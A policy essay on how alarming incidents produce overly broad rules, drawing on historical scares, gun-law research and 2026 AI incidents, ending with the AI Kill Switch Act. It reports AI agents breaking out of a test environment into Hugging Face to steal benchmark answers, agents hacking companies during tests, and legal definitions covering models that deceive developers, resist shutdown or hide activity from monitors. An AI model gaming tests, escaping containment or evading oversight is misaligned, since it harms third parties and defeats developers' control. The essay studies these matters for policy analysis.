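# How Vivid Misuse Incidents Lead to Blunt Restrictions, and What This Means for AI Policy

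## What counts as a blunt restriction and what sets one off

Governments sometimes respond to one alarming event by restricting a whole technology, which mostly affects people who had no part in the event. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the AI company on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company complied by taking both offline for every customer in the world. The recent history of online platforms, encryption, drones and chemicals includes similar episodes. How does a single event lead to such a broad rule? Why do some of these rules survive while governments or courts undo others? How can anyone tell whether a rule was broader than it needed to be?

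The answers depend a good deal on what kind of event came first, and people in public debate tend to use the word "incident" for events that have little in common.

### Misuse, accidents, near misses and scares

A *misuse incident* is a deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes two clear examples. Swindlers used AI in a $25.6 million scam, and other people got help from AI in planning attacks with explosives. In an *accident*, nobody intends the harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

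A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A *capability scare* is alarm at what a technology could do, before anyone has done harm with it. Anthropic set off a capability scare in April 2026 when it announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. The paper calls Mythos a *warning shot*, the usual term in AI policy for an incident short of catastrophe that people expect to alert governments to a larger danger. The term fits Mythos only loosely, because there had been a demonstration but no incident.

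Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger (*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, 2024). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which essentially means harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, where this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. New York first tied its definition to a threshold of critical harm, set at 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion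 dollars in damage, and then adopted California's definition. The definition determines which events officials hear about early, while there is still time to prepare something better than a ban.

Much of the alarm over AI in 2026 came from capability scares and from systems failing on their own. The episode that drew the most attention began when researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave two models a set of hard cybersecurity problems. The models tried to get a high score by stealing the answers. With no human attacker involved, they broke out of their isolated test environment and into the databases of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies after mistakenly being given internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's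 *Artificial intelligence*. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the danger arose in development and testing, before the public had used the models. One of OpenAI's two models had already been publicly released, but they are right about where the failure occurred.

The label matters because each kind of event calls for a different remedy. A rule may identify or deter a person who deliberately misuses a tool, or merely push them towards another one. An accident involves no such person, so checking customers' identities does nothing to prevent the next one. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, criticises the response to the Hugging Face breach for this kind of mismatch. One day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build the means to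 shut their systems down. Klonick calls kill switches a "blunt weapon" and argues that they address the problem of a machine too powerful to contain, whereas the breach revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment. Her criticism of the kill-switch requirement is fair, but it is less fair to the bill as a whole, which would also require companies to report safety incidents, a remedy she also proposes.

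Misuse is still not rare. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news held about 2,700 records for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025, and it passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference found that fraud, impersonation and other misuse figure prominently among them. The totals are a rough guide at best, because software collects and sorts press reports, and a rise in records may partly reflect a rise in coverage. Although ordinary frauds and fakes are common in the records, the order that took two leading models offline for every customer in the world followed a scare in which Anthropic knew of no harmful result.

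### From an event to a rule

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition, set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal possible future harm, as long as policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so a capability scare can qualify. He also uses the term *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. A *policy window* is the short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass.

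These terms cover the early part of a longer sequence. An incident or scare attracts attention, and someone attaches a proposal to it, often one that predates the event. A government turns the proposal into a rule. The rule affects the people it was aimed at and everyone else it covers, and those effects help determine whether it survives. Most events never get through the whole sequence. After a capability scare, officials face the unusual difficulty of choosing a remedy before anyone has seen what the harm looks like.

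A *blunt restriction* is a rule that covers far more people or uses than those that cause the harm. A *targeted restriction* is limited to the uses, quantities, users or models most closely tied to the harm. Bluntness is a matter of degree, and it differs from severity. A total ban on one dangerous substance can be severe but narrow, while a short form required of everyone who buys any chemical is mild but blunt. A rule can also be blunter in practice than its text suggests, as when the June order named only foreign nationals but everybody lost access.

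*Displacement* is the movement of harmful or lawful activity to substitutes that the rule does not reach. The Hugging Face breach is a small example in which defenders were displaced. When the company's staff turned to a commercial AI model for help against the attack, its safety guardrails blocked them, so they completed the work with an open-source Chinese model instead, according to the think tank CEPA. Those guardrails were a company's policy rather than a law, but a legal restriction can displace people in the same way.

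A restriction is *lasting* if officials still apply it in substance years later. It is *repealed*, in the broad sense used here, if a government withdraws it or replaces it with something much narrower, a court strikes it down, or it lapses. A lasting restriction may be a bad rule that remains because nobody powerful enough objects to it.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how breadth and displacement work together. Every figure in it is invented.

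Suppose a tool has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 misuse it. The government can ban the tool, which stops all 100 and burdens the other 999,900. Or it can require a licence check, which stops 90 of the misusers and burdens 5% of the lawful users, or 49,995 people. Now suppose that 80% of the misusers whom either rule stops move to a substitute and carry on. The number that matters for comparison is

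lawful users burdened ÷ (misusers stopped × (1 − share who switch)).

| | Ban | Licence check |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped at first | 100 | 90 |
| Misusers still stopped after 80% switch | 20 | 18 |
| Lawful users burdened | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Lawful users burdened per misuser stopped | 49,995 | about 2,780 |

Displacement makes both rules five times worse value than they first appear, and it leaves the gap between them unchanged: the ban burdens 18 times as many lawful users for each misuser it really stops. (If a ban drove a larger share of misusers to substitutes than a check did, the gap would widen.)

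An official choosing between the two, however, needs to compare the extra burden of the ban with the extra misuse it prevents. The ban stops two more misusers than the check and burdens another 949,905 lawful users, or roughly 475,000 for each additional misuser. If losing the tool costs each lawful user $10, the ban beats the check only when each additional misuser would otherwise have done more than about $4.75 million of damage. The $25.6 million scam would exceed that amount, but a forged invoice would fall far short of it.

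So the severity of the harm can reverse the verdict, and the table leaves it out. The table also gives every burden the same weight, though filling in a form is a smaller burden than losing the tool, and lawful users can find substitutes too. It omits deterrence as well, since a visible ban or check may dissuade people who would have become misusers next year and so aren't among the 100. The hardest omission concerns harms so large that one case is too many. If a single misuser could start an epidemic, no number of inconvenienced customers would seem excessive. But even then, 80 of the 100 misusers would still be at work with some other tool after the ban. The prospect of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason to deal with the substitutes, and a weaker one for simply widening the rule on the tool that was in the news.

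In real cases, officials seldom have these numbers in the days after an event. They may not know how many people misuse the technology or what else those people could use.

### When a broad rule is too broad

A fast or broad rule is not necessarily a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The danger of waiting depends on the harm. Software companies could use a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer. Nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the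 files needed to run it. Where a harm would be irreversible and defences would be slow to build, a hasty, overly broad rule may well be a better mistake than waiting too long, at least for a while.

Calling a rule an overreaction requires a standard, and the academic one depends partly on perception. The political scientist Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without offsetting objective or perceived benefits, which makes it "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation". If a frightened public counts reassurance as a benefit, the same ban is an overreaction to one observer and good government to another, and no evidence about the ban will settle the matter. In *Disproportionate policy response*, Maor also describes a poor fit between a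 policy's ends and its means, which is easier to check because one can ask what other means there were.

The more usable standard treats a rule as too broad if two conditions both hold: it covers many more people or uses than the harm warrants, and a narrower measure available at the time would have given about as much protection. The judgement rests on what officials knew or could readily have found out when they acted. A later absence of attacks proves little, since it may mean that the danger was never real or that the rule worked.

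People will dispute the word "available" in this standard. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a government without technical staff or tested procedures may find that a crackdown is its only option. A blunt rule issued in those conditions can meet the standard at the time, even if it results from years of neglect. It can also fail the standard later. Suppose the government in the invented example had no licensing office when the alarm broke out, and that a single misuser could do enormous damage. Banning the tool that week would be defensible. Once officials could have opened an office, they would need a new reason to keep the ban, beyond the fact that it was already in force.

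## How one vivid case comes to stand for a whole risk

Most people, including officials, seldom count cases before becoming alarmed about a danger. They judge how likely it is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. This works well enough for common things, which are easy to remember because they happen often, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason, such as a weeping parent on the evening news.

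Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a whole country can make the same mistake about a risk at once. In what they call an *availability cascade*, a risk seems more likely the more people talk about it, so belief in it spreads and reinforces itself. In an informational cascade, people who know little about toxic waste or aircraft bombs adopt the opinions of neighbours and newspapers, and others then treat their opinions as further evidence. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger stay silent because doubting a threat to children, for example, sounds callous. Their silence hides disagreement that might have made others hesitate.

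A small difference in one person's temperament can determine whether alarm spreads through a whole group. In a hypothetical street of ten people, each becomes alarmed once a certain number of others are. The most anxious person needs nobody else, the next needs one alarmed neighbour, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The most anxious person's alarm sets off the second person's, and the alarm spreads until all ten are alarmed. If the second person were slightly calmer and needed two alarmed neighbours instead of one, only the most anxious person would become alarmed, even though the facts were the same and the street's overall temperament was almost unchanged.

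Kuran and Sunstein call people who understand this process and try to start it "availability entrepreneurs". These may be campaigners, journalists, companies or officials, and they may be right. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that nobody had wanted to discuss, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. The theory explains how beliefs spread, whether or not they are true.

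### Love Canal, Alar and TWA Flight 800

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then covered the waste and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began to report residents' stories of burnt children and black sludge. Tests found carcinogens in basements near the dump, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered no threat. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area temporarily. Other residents asked why they should stay. Governor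 Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed that month to relocate 239 families.

The alarm continued despite attempts to calm it. A panel of scientists that Carey appointed in 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no visible effect. A study for the Justice Department found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before the EPA had finished reviewing it, and in May the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

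The scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the trees longer, took only months. About 1% of Alar is a carcinogen called UDMH. In early 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used unfinished rodent tests to estimate that one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim with a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned its campaign so that shoppers would hear the message from many outlets within a short time. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then schools had taken apples off the menu. One worried caller had asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling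 Alar in the United States.

TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. Kuran and Sunstein think that officials privately doubted the rumours but went along with them because a denial would have seemed reckless. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within another month. The measures cost taxpayers about $400 million a year, and one estimate of the cost to society exceeded $6 billion. They also made flying slower and more expensive, which pushes some travellers into driving, which is much more dangerous. In 2000 federal investigators concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in one of the aircraft's tanks, probably because of a short circuit. The attacks of September 2001 showed that fear of terrorism in the air had been reasonable, but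 the crash was not evidence for it, and the measures adopted afterwards did not stop the hijackers.

### Was the alarm mistaken?

Kuran and Sunstein say in a footnote that they picked these three scares because the cases fit their theory. In another footnote, they admit to using vivid examples to persuade readers that vivid examples mislead. Cases chosen this way can show that a cascade is possible, but not how often an alarmed public is wrong.

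On Alar, the article relies heavily on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a sceptic, and leaves the opposing view, that the case against the chemical rested on "solid science", to a footnote. The EPA later lowered its estimate of the cancer risk to 1 in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure, and a United Nations panel thought even that too high. But the campaigners' numbers imply 20 to 26 million exposed children, and at 1 in 250,000 that would mean roughly 80 to 100 cancers. One could reasonably give up a chemical that mainly kept apples on trees to prevent those cancers, though the panic was an expensive way to do it.

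Love Canal is a harder case for the article. State researchers later traced the 6,181 former residents whom officials had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports 725 deaths by 1996, 1.04 times the number expected from death rates in the state outside New York City. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 1.12, so there was no clear excess. Fatal heart attacks were 39% above the state's rate but in line with the surrounding county's. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and road accidents, were 41% above the state's rate. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), by the same team, reports slightly fewer cancers than expected overall. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above expectation, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The team also dismissed the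 famous chromosome study, which had tested a few volunteers without a control group.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics, but Kuran and Sunstein went too far when they wondered in passing whether the contamination occurred at all. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, found significantly more premature births among babies born there before the evacuation than in the state as a whole. Blood samples from the period showed higher levels of two industrial chemicals in the people who had lived closest to the canal. State officials had also seen early signs of trouble. In April 1980, a month before Carter's second order, a provisional paper by Vianna, Polan and colleagues, *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area*, offered evidence that miscarriage and low birth weight might be early indicators of toxicity.

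The follow-up studies found an ordinary death rate among Love Canal residents, but the government had moved these people away, so the rate cannot show what would have happened to families who stayed. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) adds that the residents were still fairly young in 1996 and that researchers could only guess at exposures before 1978. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* nonetheless treats the studies as an all-clear, while noting birth defects at double the neighbouring county's rate.

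The article's point about the next step still holds. Love Canal may well have harmed its residents, but it was one dump, and even a correct belief that it was badly contaminated is little evidence of how dangerous other dumps are. By 1987, according to the EPA, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of indoor air pollution and radioactive waste, and Congress spent accordingly.

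### When people know the odds and ignore them

The availability heuristic leads people to misjudge how likely something is. With *probability neglect*, they judge a frightening risk by how bad it would be and ignore how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) takes its clearest demonstration from the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, close to the expected loss in each case. When the penalty was instead a short, painful but harmless electric shock, other people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

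Sunstein then ran his own experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with seven options from $0 to "$800 or more". He randomly divided them into four groups, which differed in the size of the risk (1 in a million or 1 in 100,000) and in whether they read a plain description of the cancer or one calling it gruesome and intensely painful.

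| Average payment (median) | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Vivid description | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

A tenfold rise in risk increased the average payment by 173% among students given the plain description and by 81% among those given the vivid one. The gap was in the direction Sunstein predicted, but with about 20 students in each group it was not statistically significant. The median payment under the vivid description did not change, partly because the form offered no amounts between $100 and $200, which could easily have hidden a real difference.

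Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the amount people would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic did not vary when the risk changed tenfold. They also report that people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

Fear is only part of the explanation. In a study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, presumably because few people have a feel for numbers that small. People answering hypothetical questions have no money at stake, and Sunstein expects markets and repeated experience to make them more careful. Still, an official who proves that a feared event is a tenth as likely as the public thinks should not expect alarm to fall to a tenth of its level. Reassurance may even increase alarm.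 When the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting government and industry estimates of a risk, they put more weight on the more alarming one, whichever side it came from.

Sunstein concedes that focusing on the worst case may be a sensible policy when nobody can assign a probability to a harm. This matters a great deal for new technologies such as advanced AI, where much of the argument is over whether anyone can assign such probabilities.

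### Bad arithmetic or different values

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, is more generous to the public. Experts mostly count expected deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it, who bears it and how much they dread it. Kuran and Sunstein contrast the fuss over waste dumps with the 400,000 Americans whom tobacco killed each year. A reader persuaded by Slovic would answer that smokers have some choice about their risk, while a family living beside a buried chemical dump never agreed to theirs.

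Sunstein accepts that governments should give extra weight to painful deaths and to risks that fall on the poor. But he doubts that such concerns explain most disagreements between the public and experts, because he thinks experts usually know the facts better and pay attention to the odds. "Fear of Democracy" (2006), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* by Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil, gives values a larger role. It argues that people's ideas about how society should be organised shape which dangers they believe in. People who dislike inequality and distrust commerce readily believe that a factory is poisoning its neighbours, while admirers of private enterprise readily doubt it. If that is right, the expert bodies that Kuran and Sunstein want to shield from public pressure would be settling a dispute about values while claiming to correct a factual mistake.

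Values can explain why someone would pay more to avoid a gruesome cancer than a gentler one. They do not explain why anyone would pay just as much to avoid the gruesome cancer when it is ten times less likely, since a person who dreads something has all the more reason to care about the odds. Sunstein's finding therefore holds, though his small samples limit how much it can show. His remedy is weaker, because experts can correct a risk estimate, but a correct estimate does not settle whether the residents of Niagara Falls should have had to accept a risk that a company and a school board had chosen for them.

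### What makes an AI incident stick

Harm alone does not explain which AI incidents people remember. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The press barely covered it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by 3 August congressional leaders and fifteen state attorneys general had written to the company. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from that month, examines why the two incidents drew different responses.

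Older scares suggest that an identifiable victim helps a case stand for a whole risk. Television viewers in 1980 saw a Love Canal resident sob that she "just wanted to be a housewife", and Alar threatened small children. The Mexican theft had far more victims than either, but the public heard about them only as a number. Hugging Face was not a much more relatable victim, since most people had never dealt with it.

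The incident did offer a story that anyone could retell in a sentence: a machine escaped from a laboratory and attacked somebody, as machines do in films. The essay contrasts this with the charts of rising capability that specialists show politicians who know little about computers. Having a familiar villain seems to matter less than having such a story. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. No villain is more familiar to Washington than China, and the news made front pages, but it led to little more than a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

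The essay favours the explanation that the July incidents drew attention because the AI companies themselves said they mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had disclosed an earlier escape by its Mythos model in a 244-page technical document, and only specialist outlets covered reports of an apparently fully automated ransomware attacker. The Chinese case counts against this explanation, because Anthropic had publicised it too. Repetition may be a better explanation, since Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures came soon after OpenAI's and each made the others easier to recall. The essay acknowledges that the July breach was also more serious in one respect, because OpenAI's model had devised a way to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. There are too few incidents to tell how much each factor contributed.

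AI companies play an unusual part in this by historical standards. The maker of Alar had every reason to play down its danger, whereas some AI companies announce how dangerous their own models are. They may do this from conscience or to advertise how powerful the models are, but either way each announcement adds another memorable example.

Polls suggest that the summer's incidents hardly changed the public's mind about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March whether AI would do "more good than harm" or "more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) reports that interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026),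 published after the incidents, put the figure at 53%, so the large shift had come before the July disclosures.

Opinion about the pace of AI was just as steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in a survey from 17 to 23 February, when 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll. Differences in pollster and wording can easily hide a real change, though. YouGov (2026) got 71% from a similar question in early May. Three weeks later, in The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 adult citizens, the share was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the national figure must have been lower than 71%. A better test would question the same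 people before and after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a good baseline for one because it interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in its previous survey.

The party figures don't fit the expectation that AI will divide Americans by cultural outlook. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) likewise found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation, in an online survey of 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August. This agreement could weaken once the parties take opposing positions.

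The public did not come to equate AI risk with an escaped machine either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, although the summer's news had been almost entirely about agents. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

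Voters can be this concerned about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If the July incidents did not change that ranking much, a politician who wants to restrict AI has a large majority in favour of doing something, but very few voters who will look closely at the restrictions.

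## When public alarm becomes law and when it does not

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans wanted tighter control of AI, and members of Congress had written several bills to provide it. By early December Congress had enacted none of them. This fits political scientists' accounts of how laws come about, in which public alarm is only one of several things a law needs.

### Problems, proposals and politics

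John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", divided policymaking into three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention, and officials learn about them from statistics, reviews of existing programmes and sudden events. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream covers elections, interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. An issue reaches the top of the government's agenda when somebody joins the three streams. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define the term as someone who invests considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Kingdon's theory was about which issues governments take up, and later scholars extended it to the passing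 of laws.

Public attention shifts much faster than people can develop proposals. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most policy windows close before anybody can use them, because specialists need a long time to develop a solution and get others used to it. Anyone with a draft ready therefore has a large advantage over someone who starts writing on the day of a disaster. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are also technically sound and easy to carry out. However, a draft written before an event may address a different problem from the one the event revealed.

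Kingdon used "focusing event" to include powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience, which Birkland (2018) argues was too broad. His stricter definition requires, among other things, that the event be fairly rare and that its harm fall on a particular place or community. Researchers can then list events without first asking what came of them, and many turn out to have changed very little. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that one is more likely to open as experience of the same problem accumulates. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after natural disasters and industrial accidents, some groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it.

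Some events break a deadlock. Congress had argued for years over oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. But a theory of policy windows can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because its supporters can say that the window was open if a law passes and that it closed too soon if none does. A proper test needs many similar events, including those that led to no new law. American mass shootings are, unfortunately, common enough to provide such a test.

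### Gun laws after mass shootings

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on the 20,409 firearm bills introduced in all 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It also uses a list of 169 mass shootings, defined as incidents unrelated to gangs or other crime in which at least four people died, at least three of them neither relatives nor partners of the killer. Such shootings account for about 0.13% of American gun deaths.

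They then compared how the number of bills changed in states that had a mass shooting with how it changed in states that did not. Their model was

expected bills = exp(state + year + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year + other factors).

The state term accounts for some legislatures always introducing more gun bills than others, and the year term accounts for anything that affected the whole country. The estimated effect of a shooting is exp(β) − 1. For example, if bills rose by 10% in states without a shooting and by 26.5% in states with one, the estimated effect of the shooting would be a 15% rise, because 1.265 ÷ 1.10 = 1.15.

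The estimated increase was 15%, or about 2.4 extra gun bills in an average state in the year after a mass shooting. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3%, and each hour of gun coverage on the national evening news was associated with a 13% rise. By a rough estimate, 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun murders to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. When Luca and colleagues assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effect disappeared, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

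Laws were another matter. The number enacted rose by 9%, which was not statistically significant. An average state passed about 2.6 gun laws a year, so even if the 9% is real, it amounts to roughly one extra law for every four shootings. The direction of the laws depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
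|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | +115% | fewer (not significant) |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The clearest legal consequence of a mass shooting was looser gun law in Republican states. Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in school in the year after a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, and a Republican supporter said this "allows the good guys to stop the bad." Luca and colleagues think Republican legislators act because their voters care more about the issue, and gun owners are more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters and donate money. An alarming event helps whoever has a proposal and the votes to pass it, including people who think the existing rules are the problem.

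The finding about tightening is weaker than it looks. The estimates were imprecise, and shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to significantly more tightening laws under both parties, although that result rests on only 11 observations. Luca and colleagues paid two people to classify each law from a summary, and the two agreed only 52% of the time. They dropped the disputed laws and those that readers called neutral or unclear, which left 37% of the total. Their method also cannot detect the effect of a shooting that changed laws across the whole country, because the year term absorbs it.

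Individual politicians seem to be even harder to move. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, scored 264 California legislators on how restrictive their votes on gun bills were between 2011 and 2022, then tested whether those votes changed after a mass shooting in a legislator's own district, compared with colleagues whose districts had none. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for gun control fell by 0.023 (standard error 0.066), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.15 to a rise of about 0.11. The average effect was still close to zero after adding Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Missouri and Texas, for a total of 28 shootings and 1,864 legislators. Some shootings did shift votes, but in both directions.

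Of five current and former California legislators, most told Chen and Kappelman that the shooting in their district had changed what they did, but their voting records did not support this. One Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars to defend at the next election.

The two studies may well both be right, even though Chen and Kappelman also found that legislators from affected districts did not write or co-sponsor more gun bills. They compared those legislators mainly with colleagues from elsewhere, so if a shooting led the whole legislature to introduce more bills, the comparison would miss the increase. If both results are right, alarm reliably produces proposals, while votes follow party lines much as they did before.

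However, changing minds on gun control is particularly hard, because both parties have held their positions for decades and organised groups punish defectors. AI in 2026 looked easier. Similar majorities of Democrats and Republicans favoured strict regulation, so an alarming event ought to have had a better chance of leading to new law.

### What Congress did after the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. The break-in was a containment failure, not misuse, but politicians treated it as a reason to act. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

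They could move this quickly because they already had a draft. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents the month before, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This fits Kingdon's theory, because the sponsors had a finished proposal ready when the break-in drew attention to it.

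The bill would cover companies that offer others an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off particular users or shut the system down altogether. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes an AI system resisting being shut down, hiding what it is doing from those monitoring it, pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

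After such an incident, the department could order any proportionate step, up to a full shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. By the standards set out earlier, the bill is fairly targeted in whom it covers and more careful than the June order that took two Anthropic models offline. Most of the bluntness would come from how officials used the emergency power.

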